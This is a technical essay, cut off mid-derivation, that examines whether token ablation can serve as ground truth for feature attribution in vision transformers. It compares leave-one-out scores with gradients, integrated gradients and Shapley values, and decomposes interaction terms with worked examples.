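# Token Ablation as Ground Truth for Feature Relevance in Vision Transformers

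## Patch tokens, attribution scores and what a ground truth would be

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares, turning each square into a vector, and combining the vectors through a mechanism called attention. Feature attribution estimates how much each square contributed to a given output, such as the score for "goldfish". Each square's estimate is called its attribution score or relevance, and together the scores form a heat map over the image. The most direct way to get a score is token ablation, which removes one square, runs the model again, and records how far the output moves. Because ablation is so direct, researchers often use it to grade other attribution methods, many of which use derivatives (gradients) and never remove anything. This use is disputed. Some consider ablation the right reference, while others consider it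 one attribution method among several. A third view accepts it only as a sanity check, meaning a test that can show that a gradient-based map is bad but can't confirm that it is good.

The dispute arises because a gradient heat map and an ablation map for the same image and class can disagree, and it is unclear which is right. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with a network that classifies handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, a gradient-based method put high scores on the empty space inside the ring, and single-pixel ablation did not. A person might well prefer the gradient map, since an empty middle is a good clue that the digit is a zero. Ancona and colleagues then removed pixels in the order each map gave, and found that the better map depended on how many they removed.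 The ablation map's pixels changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, the gradient map's pixels changed it more.

In transformers, attribution scores can be almost uncorrelated with ablation scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in BERT, a transformer for text, using the same gradient-based method, integrated gradients. The average correlation was -0.05 on one benchmark and 0.00 on another. In a small digit classifier with a simplified form of attention, it was -0.37. None of these networks is a full vision transformer, so the figures are only suggestive for images, but they show that the two kinds of map can't be assumed to be roughly interchangeable.

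### From image to class score

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer in its standard form. The model cuts an image of H × W pixels into squares of P × P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these values into a vector of fixed length, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The sum is the patch token. The sequence also includes a class token, a vector that does not represent any part of the image.

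The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. The "Base" model has 12, and its version with 16-pixel patches, ViT-B/16, appears throughout this literature. Each layer contains an attention step and a small feed-forward network that processes every token separately. After the last layer, a classification head converts the class token into one score per class.

Tokens affect one another only in the attention step. Three learned linear maps give each token a query, a key and a value. With these stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, and with d as the length of a key, one attention head computes

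Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The product QKᵀ contains one number for every pair of tokens. The softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to one, and each token receives an average of all the value vectors, weighted by its own row. A patch's contribution therefore depends on what the other patches contain. Because each row sums to one, dropping a token raises the weights of the remaining tokens, at least in the first layer, where nothing else has changed yet.

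### The scores and the curves

Write f(x) for the model's output for one class on the image x. Some researchers use the probability and others the raw score before the final softmax (the logit). The **leave-one-out score** of token i is

LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

A positive score means that the token supported the class. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, apply this definition to ViT-B/16. They drop one patch token from the sequence, record the change in confidence in the true class, and repeat this for each of the 196 patch tokens. Other researchers keep the sequence intact and replace the patch's content, for example with black or a blur. Either way, the map requires 196 forward passes in addition to the original one.

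**Gradient times input** costs a single backward pass:

xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Gradient × input multiplies the slope of the output at the actual image by the feature's value. A patch consists of many numbers, so its score is the sum of these products. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) pools scores this way into the 14 × 14 grid of ViT-B/16 so that methods working at different resolutions can be compared.

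**Integrated gradients** replaces the single slope with an average. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, pick a baseline image x′, usually black, move in a straight line from x′ to x, and average the gradient along the way:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

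The **Shapley value** comes from cooperative game theory. Tokens are added one by one to an empty image, and token i's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it is added, taken over all possible orders. The leave-one-out score is the change when token i is added last. This happens in one of every 196 orders, so, as Kang and colleagues point out, the leave-one-out score has a weight of 1/196 in the Shapley value. The remaining weight goes to changes measured while other tokens are still missing. Enumerating all 196! orders is infeasible, so researchers sample them, and each sampled order takes about one model run per token.

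Deletion and insertion curves instead evaluate a finished map. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defines the **deletion curve** as the class probability plotted against the fraction of pixels removed, starting with the highest-scoring pixels. A good map makes the probability drop early, so the area under the curve is small. The **insertion curve** starts from an empty or heavily blurred canvas and adds pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant grey, but used a blurred canvas for insertion because they worried that an oval region on a plain canvas might look like a balloon to the classifier. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) adds that sharp maps that pick out a few regions score better on deletion, while more spread-out maps score better on insertion.

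Current work routinely uses variations of these procedures. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) deletes ranked tokens in at most 20 groups, because removing them one at a time would require a forward pass for each token. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes only the ten top-ranked patches and measures the drop in the probability of the target word. *Matryoshka attribution* instead keeps the top-ranked patches and replaces the rest. All three use ablation as the standard for evaluating another method.

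Leave-one-out scores and deletion curves are different standards for judging relevance. You et al. graded rankings by the gap between two removal curves, one that starts with the least relevant tokens and one that starts with the most relevant, where a wider gap is better. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the ranking by leave-one-out scores reached 3.14. CP-LRP, a method that passes the output backwards through the network by fixed rules and removes no tokens, reached 6.75. If leave-one-out were the correct answer for this test too, no other ranking should score higher. The likely reason for the difference is that the curves remove many tokens together, while a leave-one-out score measures only the effect of removing a single token.

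### Why the methods agree in a linear model

For a linear model there is little to argue about. Take three features and the function

f(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃, at x = (4, 1, 2)

so that f(x) = 8 + 3 − 2 = 9. Let removal mean setting a feature to zero.

- Leave-one-out: without x₁ the output is 1, a drop of 8. Without x₂ it is 6, a drop of 3. Without x₃ it rises to 11, so the score is −2.
- Gradient times input: the slopes are 2, 3 and −1, and the products are 8, 3 and −2.
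- Integrated gradients with a zero baseline: the slopes are the same everywhere on the path, so averaging them changes nothing. Again 8, 3 and −2.
- Shapley values: adding x₁ raises the output by 8 whether or not the other two are present, and likewise for x₂ and x₃, so every order gives 8, 3 and −2.

The scores add up to the output. They also predict the effect of removing features together. Removing both x₁ and x₂ lowers the output by 11, which is 8 + 3. Deleting the features from highest score to lowest gives the outputs 9, 1, −2, 0, and no other order gives a lower output at any step. Each score is the feature's coefficient times its distance from its baseline, which Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) call the canonical definition for linear models in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*.

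This is, I'd suggest to any reader tempted by ablation, where most of its appeal comes from.

In a linear model, every reasonable definition of feature relevance gives the same scores, and ablation measures them by experiment, without any theory. It is therefore natural to trust ablation in other models too.

Ancona and colleagues compared leave-one-out with zero replacement against four gradient-based methods, including gradient times input and integrated gradients. They proved that a method's scores add up to the change in output for every group of features removed together, whatever the group's size, only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. In that case, all five methods give the same scores. One of their networks, a very shallow text classifier, came close to this because each word contributed almost independently of its context, and the methods' scores agreed.

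Attribution methods can disagree about a non-linear function even when it has only one feature. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives a score of 0. Removing the feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out gives 1. Integrated gradients also gives 1, because its path crosses the rising part of the function. When two or more features interact, leave-one-out, integrated gradients and Shapley values can also differ from one another. These disagreements can arise in a vision transformer because every layer has non-linear steps, such as the softmax.

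### Three meanings of relevance

Part of the quarrel over which map is right is a quarrel about words, because "relevance" can mean at least three things.

Relevance can mean the *effect of removal*, which is how the output would differ if the patch were absent. Leave-one-out measures this by definition. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a way of finding a cause by comparing cases that differ in one circumstance. They count 26 existing methods that simulate the removal of features, which differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they examine and how they summarise the result. Leave-one-out is one combination of those choices, which is a fair argument for seeing it as one method among several.

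Relevance can also mean *local sensitivity*, which is how much the output would change if the patch changed very slightly. The plain gradient measures this. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a forecast of capital, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, for two investments of $100,000 and $1,000. An extra dollar adds $10 to the final sum if it goes into the second investment and $1.05 if it goes into the first, yet the first investment accounts for $105,000 of that sum and the second for $10,000. Both rankings are correct, because sensitivity and the effect of removal differ even in a linear model, where the gradient has to be multiplied by the input to give the effect of removal.

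The third meaning is a *share of the output*. Here the scores must add up to the whole, as they do for integrated gradients and Shapley values. Leave-one-out scores aren't guaranteed to do this outside the linear case, so it is a mistake to read one as "this patch supplied 12% of the score", even if the measurement is perfect.

An ablation map and a gradient map can therefore disagree without either being wrong. A low correlation with leave-one-out scores is evidence against the gradient map if the claim is about the effect of removing tokens, but very weak evidence if the claim is about sensitivity.

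### What a ground truth would have to satisfy

A ground truth is a reference known to be correct independently of the method under test. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, state that no ground-truth attributions exist for ordinary networks. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, call human-independent ground truth rare outside synthetic settings.

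A candidate ground truth would first have to specify one quantity, by fixing a meaning of relevance, an output (probability or logit) and a definition of "absent". *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested nine replacement values for removed input on a vision transformer and found the deletion metric too dependent on that choice to be reliable. The ground truth should also depend only on the function the model computes, so that two networks with identical outputs on every input get identical scores. Leave-one-out meets this requirement, as You et al. note.

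The reference also has to isolate the cause of a bad score. When a map scores badly, the attribution method may be wrong, the model may really depend on something odd, or altering the image may have disrupted the model. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no empirical test they could think of distinguished these cases. This looks like the hardest requirement for ablation to meet, since every ablated image is an altered image. Rao and colleagues avoid the problem by building networks in which some image regions cannot affect a given class score, so any relevance assigned to those regions is an error. But this construction does not determine how much relevance each of the other regions deserves.

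All of this concerns *faithfulness*, the match between the scores and what the model computes. Agreement with human judgement is a separate property, but the two are easy to confuse because human judgement is much easier to collect. A common test of agreement checks whether the highest score falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that if a classifier uses the road to recognise a car, a map that highlights the road is correct, but the box test penalises it.

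Kang and colleagues use that mismatch to diagnose the model. They divide the average leave-one-out score of the tokens outside the box by the average for the tokens inside it, and treat a ratio above 1 as a sign that the model depends on something in the background, such as a watermark. If the box were used to grade the attribution map instead, a map that correctly showed this dependence would be marked wrong.

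## The case for treating ablation as the reference

When Solha Kang and colleagues found a high score outside the box on their watermark maps, they attributed it to the classifier rather than to an error in the map, because they had removed that very patch and seen the confidence fall. Anyone who found such a score on a gradient map would have to consider that the map might be wrong. People who treat ablation as the reference for other attribution methods base their case on this difference.

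### An intervention with a definite answer

A gradient describes how the output responds to very small changes in the image. An attention weight is one token's share of an average inside one attention head, and later layers may not use that average. Predicting from either number what the model would do without a patch requires an added assumption, for instance that the gradient stays constant as the patch is changed to a black square. Ablation doesn't need that assumption, because the researcher runs the model without the patch and records the output. Kang and colleagues list three consequences: each score comes from a single, well-defined altered input, a second run gives the same number, and a token whose removal changes nothing scores exactly zero.

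You et al. hold this view almost without qualification. To find a metric that "reflects the true contribution of each input feature", they propose the leave-one-out score. In their experiments, they evaluate the other methods against these scores, which they call ground-truth feature importance.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), a study of language models, defines tokens as influential if removing them would substantially change what the model generates. Ablation measures influence directly under this definition, and every other method can only estimate it.

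The best argument for treating ablation as the reference is probably that it gives attribution scores a meaning that can be tested. If a gradient map gives a patch the highest score in the image, but removing the patch, alone or with others, never changes the output, it is hard to say what the score measures. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore treat attribution scores as predictions. They add up the scores of a group of tokens to predict the effect of removing that group, then compare many such predictions with the real effects. The rank correlation between the two is the **linear datamodeling score** (LDS). This test can show that a heat map is wrong even when it looks sensible.

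When relevance means local sensitivity, a defender of gradients can test them by changing a patch very slightly and checking whether the output changes as the gradient predicts. This test is also an intervention. The argument for ablation therefore supports checking attributions against some kind of intervention, but a further argument is needed to show that the intervention should be removal.

The usual reason for treating ablation as the reference is practical. People who inspect a classifier often want to know what it would have predicted without part of the image. For example, they may want to know whether it would still have predicted "goldfish" without the watermark, or flagged a mammogram without the tissue outside the breast. Ablation at least addresses these questions, which the gradient at the original image doesn't settle.

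### The same function gets the same scores

The second argument is **implementation invariance**, the earlier requirement that scores depend only on the function a model computes. Leave-one-out meets this requirement because its formula contains only outputs, while many methods that use a network's internals fail it.

You and colleagues show the failure for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the family that includes CP-LRP and divides the output score among the inputs of each layer in turn. AttnLRP, a version for transformers, has a simple rule for multiplication: each of the two factors gets half. Take

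f(x) = x₁x₂x₃, at x = (2, 3, 4)

so that f(x) = 24. One network might compute (x₁x₂)x₃. The rule gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which then splits into 6 and 6, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. Another network might compute x₁(x₂x₃), and there the same rule gives 12, 6 and 6. The first and third features have swapped scores because of where the brackets are. Leave-one-out gives 24 for every feature in both networks, since setting any one of them to zero takes the output to zero.

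The same thing happens in a trained model. You et al. built two digit classifiers with shared weights and attention without softmax. One computes (QKᵀ)V and the other computes Q(KᵀV), which are equal, so the classifiers behave identically. Their leave-one-out maps were identical, but their AttnLRP maps correlated at only 0.79.

This is a good argument against AttnLRP, but it doesn't favor ablation over every other method. Integrated gradients also gave identical maps for the two networks, and gradient times input would too, because a derivative depends only on the function the network computes. You et al. accept that invariance is necessary but not sufficient, since integrated gradients pass the test and still disagree with leave-one-out. Only the first argument gives a reason to prefer ablation to integrated gradients.

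When ablation means dropping a token from the sequence, invariance requires a stronger condition than agreement on images. Every image classifier has an output for an image with a grey square in it, but a convolutional network, which slides small filters over a full grid of pixels, has no output for an incomplete sequence of 195 patch tokens. Two transformers could agree on every complete image and still give different outputs for incomplete sequences, so their token-dropping scores would differ. The scores are invariant only if "the function" means the function from sets of tokens to class scores.

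### Dropping tokens to see what a classifier relies on

Kang and colleagues apply this view to vision transformers in their study of spurious correlations, meaning cues that happen to occur with a class without being part of it. They drop tokens rather than paint over them, partly because black, grey or blurred squares add something new to the image, and a model may react to the square itself, an effect known as missingness bias. Convolutional networks need a value for every pixel, so removed regions have to be filled in. A transformer accepts a sequence of any length, and earlier work on faster vision transformers had found that many patch tokens can be removed with little loss of accuracy. Dropping tokens also avoids the need to choose a replacement value. Kang and colleagues conclude that the shortened sequence stays within the model's natural input space, so the change in output isolates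 the loss of information. Their interpretation of the scores depends heavily on that inference.

The study used the ImageNet validation set, about 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, each with a hand-drawn box around the object. It excluded 11,221 images whose box covered more than 160 tokens, because those have hardly any background. Of the remaining images, 26,317 were classified correctly by all three models tested and 12,458 were misclassified by at least one. The models share the ViT-B/16 architecture but differ in training. One learned from labelled images. DINO first learned without labels, by having a student network match a teacher network, and MAE (masked autoencoder) first learned to reconstruct missing parts of images.

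Besides the ratio of average scores outside and inside the box, Kang and colleagues computed a ratio of maxima: the highest score outside the box divided by the highest score inside it. A single influential watermark token can push the second ratio above 1 even when the rest of the background has no effect. These are the means over all images in each group:

| Ratio, outside to inside the box | Images | Labelled training | DINO | MAE |
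|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | all models correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Maxima | at least one model wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Averages | all models correct | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Averages | at least one model wrong | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

On correctly classified images, DINO depended on the background much less than the other two models. The architecture can't explain this difference, so it comes from training. Kang and colleagues also conclude that models rely less on spurious cues when they classify correctly. The ratio of maxima supports this for all three models, but the ratio of averages contradicts it for two of them. The spread is also very wide. The 0.94 for the model trained with labels has a standard deviation of 1.64.

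Among correctly classified images, the same three classes had the highest ratios of maxima in every model: space bar, puck and ping-pong ball. With labelled training, their mean ratios were 4.99, 3.84 and 3.35. A ping-pong ball may fit inside a single token, so it is not surprising that the model relies on players and a table. Whether this reliance is "spurious" is debatable. Kang and colleagues went through several hundred high-scoring images and found tiny objects, people in sports scenes, inconsistent boxes and nearly identical classes, as well as watermarks. In all of these cases, the ablation result can be right even if the label "spurious" is wrong, because only the label depends on the box.

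They checked the maps in two ways. First, they compared them with GradCAM, a common gradient-based heat map, by masking the tokens each ranked highest. In the model trained with labels, masking one token lowered confidence by 0.06 with the leave-one-out ranking and by 0.02 with GradCAM. The larger drop for leave-one-out is close to guaranteed, because that method ranks first the token whose removal lowers confidence most. With 20 tokens, the drops were 0.20 and 0.11. This result is more informative, because scores measured one token at a time might well have failed to predict the effect of removing 20, but the test still uses one kind of ablation to evaluate another.

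The second check used noise instead of removal. On 4,375 images from 20 classes, Kang and colleagues added noise to the regions that people had marked as the core of the object, then to everything else, and compared the two drops in confidence. The noise test and the ratio of averages agreed on whether the model relied mainly on the background for 79.5% of images with DINO, but for only 59.5% with the model trained on labels, which is weak agreement for a yes-or-no verdict. Noise and removal seem to measure different things, even when applied to the same region of the same image. Kang and colleagues add that they have not validated their scores against known cases of spurious correlation, because labels for such cases rarely exist at scale.

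### Ablation effects as training targets

The main practical objection to leave-one-out is that it takes a lot of compute, especially for language models, whose prompts may contain thousands of tokens. Some researchers have responded by training predictors that estimate ablation results with less compute. Their use of ablation results as the training target suggests that they consider those results correct.

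Attention weights on their own are an unreliable substitute for ablation, though they are convenient because the model already computes them. When Kang and colleagues recomputed their ratio of averages from attention maps, the result correlated with the leave-one-out version at 0.81 for DINO but only 0.23 for the model trained with labels, both on correctly classified images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that attention weights are unreliable because they are averaged over heads. In one of their examples, a language model answers a question about field goals in a football report. One head attends to the three distances that the answer mentions, while others attend to apparently unrelated words.

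Their method, AT2, learns how much to trust each head. The score of a source s, which can be a token or a sentence, is

score(s) = Σ θₗₕ · Attnₗₕ(s)

where the sum runs over all layers l and heads h, Attnₗₕ(s) is the attention that head h in layer l pays to s while the model writes its response, and θₗₕ is a learned coefficient. For training, they took 2,000 examples and ran 32 random ablations on each, which comes to 64,000 forward passes. Each ablation removes every source with probability 1/2 by masking its tokens in all layers and heads. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining sources correlated as closely as possible with the model's actual probability of giving the original response, on a log-odds scale.

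Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three language models with at most 8 billion parameters. It predicted ablation effects about as well as models fitted separately to each example with many ablations, and better than gradients or average attention. Once trained, it took less than half the time of a single forward pass. They also tested AT2 by measuring answer quality instead of ablation effects. On HotpotQA, where each question needs two passages out of several, the language model answered better when they kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest. So the scores carry some information about which passages matter for the answer, and not just about other ablations.

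Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights "only consider the first-order effects of ablations". In AT2's formula, a sentence contributes the same amount regardless of which other sentences are removed. But if two sentences state the same fact, removing either one alone may have little effect on the model's output while removing both has a large effect, which a sum of two fixed scores cannot represent.

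In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to images. They studied vision-language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and wanted to show which parts of the image each step uses. Their method, vStream, groups the vision tokens into regions, typically 16 to 128, each roughly matching an object or a block of text. They remove a region by blocking all attention to it, and measure the effect as the drop in the log-probability of the text the model had written. They describe this effect as "a ground-truth signal to be efficiently approximated". The predictor is again a weighted sum of attention with one weight per head, and training on 2,000 examples took about four and a half hours on one GPU.

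On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, vStream's predictions had an average LDS of 0.72 over five kinds of task, and the average on three other models was 0.70. The squared correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.65, so roughly a third of the variation remained unexplained. On Qwen3-VL, AttnLRP reached 0.71, gradients with respect to the pixels 0.64, and average attention 0.40. Random scores reached 0.31, which is odd because their correlation should be about zero. It therefore seems safer to compare vStream with 0.31 than with zero. A second measure doesn't have this problem. Removing the five top-ranked regions lowered the log-probability by 1.00, while removing five random ones lowered it by 0.10.

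vStream is clearly faster than AttnLRP, taking 0.024 seconds per ten generated tokens compared with 2.6. It transfers less well, and when Seil Kang and colleagues trained a version on one kind of task and tested it on another, its LDS was between 0.53 and 0.65.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to state the outcome of an ablation in words. In one set-up, they removed part of a prompt, such as a hint that the answer is B, and recorded whether the model's answer changed and what the new answer was. They then trained a second model to predict both. They report that a model learns to predict its own ablation outcomes better than a different model learns to predict them.

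These results show that ablation effects are regular enough to learn, which would be surprising if they were mostly artifacts of damaged inputs. But the results don't show that these effects constitute relevance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention that other researchers have trained networks in much the same way to predict Shapley values, a rival standard.

### One family, several references

Covert, Lundberg and Lee's framework for removal-based explanations helps show what "ablation" has meant in each of these cases, because it separates how a method removes features, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence.

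| Work | How the feature goes | Output | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solha Kang and colleagues | dropped from the sequence | probability of the true class | one removal per token |
| You and colleagues | attention mask (text) or zero (pixels) | logit | one removal per feature |
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues | attention mask | log-odds of the response | weighted attention, fitted to random ablations |
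| Seil Kang and colleagues | attention mask | log-probability of the text | weighted attention, fitted to random ablations |

The last column matters most because methods that use ablation as the ground truth can still give different numbers for the same token. Leave-one-out removes one token from an otherwise complete input. AT2 learns from inputs with about half of the sources missing. So does ContextCite, an earlier method that fits a separate linear model to random ablations of each prompt and that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use as a benchmark.

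Solha Kang and colleagues point out that leave-one-out is itself a kind of linear fit, which makes the comparison easy. Let vᵢ be 1 if token i is present and 0 if it is absent, and approximate the model's output by

g(v) = b + Σ wᵢvᵢ

If g must match the model's output exactly on the full input and on every input missing one token, then wᵢ equals the leave-one-out score of token i, because removing that token lowers g by wᵢ and the model's output by the score. Leave-one-out scores are therefore the coefficients of a linear model that ignores every input with two or more tokens missing. If g is instead fitted by ordinary least squares with equal weight on every combination of present and absent tokens, wᵢ is the average effect of token i over all combinations of the other tokens. ContextCite approximates this fit but adds a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero.

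If f(x) = x₁x₂x₃ = 24 and removing a feature sets it to zero, each feature has a leave-one-out score of 24. The equal-weight fit gives each feature a score of 6, because x₁ makes a difference only when x₂ and x₃ are both present, which is one of their four possible combinations. The Shapley value is 8, because x₁ makes a difference only when it is added last, which happens in a third of the possible orders. All three scores use the same function and the same removal method, and none contains measurement error.

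The claim that ablation is the reference is incomplete unless it specifies what else is present when the token is removed and how the token is removed. You et al. concede that their masking may shift the input away from anything the model saw in training. A defender of ablation can accept both points. The measured output is still the model's real response to that input, though the input's strangeness may change what we can conclude from it about ordinary images.

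For a given model, image, output, set of retained tokens and removal method, a correctly run ablation shows what the model outputs. If someone reads a gradient map as a prediction of that output and the two differ, the map is wrong. This claim is strong, but narrower than "ablation is ground truth". The dispute is over whether people who ask how relevant a patch is are asking about this output.

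## Why removing one token does not measure its contribution in a non-linear model

A leave-one-out score accurately measures how much the output changes when one token is removed, but in a non-linear model that change usually isn't the token's contribution. Part of the output may require two tokens together. Removing either token removes that whole part, so both scores include it. Other parts may remain no matter which single token is removed, so no score includes them.

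### Splitting the output into interaction terms

Let f(S) be the model's output when only the tokens in the set S are present. If N is the set of all patch tokens, f(N) is the output on the full image and f(∅) is the output with no patches at all. Any such function splits into a sum with one term for each subset T of S:

f(S) = Σ m(T), over all T ⊆ S

The term m(T) is the part of the output that appears only when every token in T is present, and that no smaller group accounts for. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) works the terms out for two tokens:

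- m(∅) = f(∅)
- m({1}) = f({1}) − f(∅)
- m({2}) = f({2}) − f(∅)
- m({1,2}) = f({1,2}) − f({1}) − f({2}) + f(∅)

The signs keep alternating in the same way for larger sets. Mathematicians call this the Möbius transform, and game theorists call the terms Harsanyi dividends. The split requires no assumptions about the model, but it has one term for each subset of tokens. An image with 196 patch tokens has 2¹⁹⁶ subsets, about 10⁵⁹, of which 19,110 are pairs.

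The leave-one-out score now follows in one step. The full output contains every term, and the output without token i contains every term that doesn't involve i, so

f(N) − f(N without i) = Σ m(T), over all T that contain i

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) gives the general rule that adding token i to a set C brings in the terms that contain i and whose other members are all in C. In leave-one-out, C is all the other tokens, so token i's score includes every term containing i in full. If five tokens interact, all five scores include the whole interaction. The leave-one-out scores of an image therefore sum to Σ |T| · m(T), where m(T) is the term for token set T and |T| is the number of tokens in T. The output changes by only Σ m(T) between the empty image and the full one.

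The Shapley value of token i is Σ m(T)/|T| over the same terms, so each term is shared equally among its members (*Generalized Functional ANOVA*, 2026). Inserting token i alone into an empty image gives m({i}), which includes no interactions. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) call the insertion value a pure effect, the Shapley value a partial effect and the leave-one-out value a full effect, ordered from least to most interaction included.

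A polynomial in *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) puts all of them on one scale:

gᵢ(t) = Σ m(T) · t^(|T|−1), over all T that contain i

Here t can be read as the probability that each of the other tokens is present, and gᵢ(t) as the average effect of adding token i. Setting t = 0 gives the effect of inserting token i alone, and t = 1 gives leave-one-out. Setting t = 1/2 gives the equal-weight linear fit that ContextCite approximates. Averaging over all t from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, because the average of t^(k−1) is 1/k. Leave-one-out is slightly awkward as a neutral reference because it is at one end of this range.

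### Five small functions

The table applies these formulas to functions small enough to check by hand. In the first four, the output is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and all tokens are present in the image being explained.

| Output | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Inserted alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if at least one of two tokens is present (OR) | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| 1 if both tokens are present (AND) | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
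| 1 if exactly one of two is present (XOR) | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1 if at least two of three are present | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 each | 0, 0, 0 |
| x₁x₂x₃ at 2, 3, 4 | 24 each | 8 each | 0 each |

An OR function represents redundancy. Suppose a photograph shows two goldfish, and either is enough for the classifier. The terms are m({1}) = 1, m({2}) = 1 and m({1,2}) = −1, so the negative interaction cancels each fish's own effect. Leave-one-out therefore gives both fish zero, although removing both would reduce the output to zero. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give an example from text, in which a classifier that detects French still recognises a long French sentence after someone swaps one word for an English one. Every word then looks unimportant, although the classifier has no evidence other than the words.

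AND outputs 1 only when both tokens are present. Its only non-zero term is m({1,2}) = 1, and each token's score includes all of it. For the product, the only non-zero term is m({1,2,3}) = 24, so every feature scores 24. The three scores add up to 72, although the output is 24.

MacLeod and colleagues use XOR to show that even the sign of a token's effect can depend on which other tokens are present. In the table, adding either token raises the output when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present.

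The methods in the table differ in how they divide an interaction, not in whether they use gradients. For the product, gradient times input gives 24 to every feature, as ablation does. The slope with respect to x₁, for example, is x₂x₃ = 12, and 12 times 2 is 24. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each feature 8, the same as Shapley.

The terms also depend on how a researcher removes a token. Take the function x₁x₂ at (2, 3). Replacing removed inputs with 0 makes the whole output of 6 a single interaction term, and both leave-one-out scores are 6. Replacing them with 1 gives an output of 1 when both are removed, separate terms of 1 and 2, an interaction of 2, and leave-one-out scores of 3 and 4. For a product of two features, Fumagalli and colleagues give a general formula in which the interaction is proportional to (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the replacement values.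 The strength of the interaction between two patches therefore depends on both the model and the removal method.

### A map of single scores doesn't reveal its interactions

We can sometimes tell that interactions have spoiled a leave-one-out map because the scores don't add up to the output, as with the total of 72. This check doesn't work in general. Butler and colleagues note that interactions can't be detected from the attributions alone, and a small example proves it for leave-one-out.

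Two models can have identical leave-one-out scores but use their tokens quite differently. For example, models A and B each take four tokens. Model A outputs the AND of tokens 1 and 2 plus the OR of tokens 3 and 4. Model B outputs the number of tokens present among 1 and 2, and ignores tokens 3 and 4. With all four tokens present, both models output 2, and both have leave-one-out scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 2 as they should. But removing tokens 1 and 2 together lowers model A's output by 1 and model B's by 2, while removing tokens 3 and 4 together lowers model A's output by 1 and leaves model B's unchanged.

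Under leave-one-out, a token whose removal changes nothing scores exactly zero, which Solha Kang and colleagues counted in the method's favour. But a token can score zero for two reasons. Either every term that contains the token is zero and the token is irrelevant, or the terms are large and cancel, as they do for tokens 3 and 4 in model A.

MacLeod and colleagues suggest a cheap check, which they describe for attention heads and which works equally well for patches: ablate a set of them together, and compare the change with the sum of the single ablations. For two tokens i and j the subset expansion gives the difference exactly:

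LOOᵢ + LOOⱼ − (drop when both go) = Σ m(T), over all T that contain both i and j

A negative result, such as 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for OR, means the two tokens are redundant on balance. A positive result, such as 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for AND, means they are needed jointly. A result of zero is harder to interpret because, as MacLeod and colleagues acknowledge, the interaction terms may be absent or may cancel. Testing every pair in one image takes 19,110 extra forward passes. Most papers that report leave-one-out maps don't attempt this, and MacLeod and colleagues point out that leaving interactions unmeasured means assuming they are 0.

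Butler and colleagues apply integrated gradients twice, which splits each feature's score into parts for pairs of features. For an additive model, all the parts for pairs of different features are zero. They fitted a model to 500 samples from a synthetic function of eight features, some of which were multiplied together, and the method recovered those products. Eight features is far fewer than 196 patches, but the method does measure interactions instead of assuming there are none.

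### What deleting a token does to a softmax average

OR and AND are toy functions, but the attention step in a vision transformer also produces interactions between patches, even when each patch supplies its evidence independently of the others. The following derivation uses the softmax formula, not measurements on a trained model.

Consider one attention head from which the class token reads an average of the patches,

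F = Σ aⱼvⱼ

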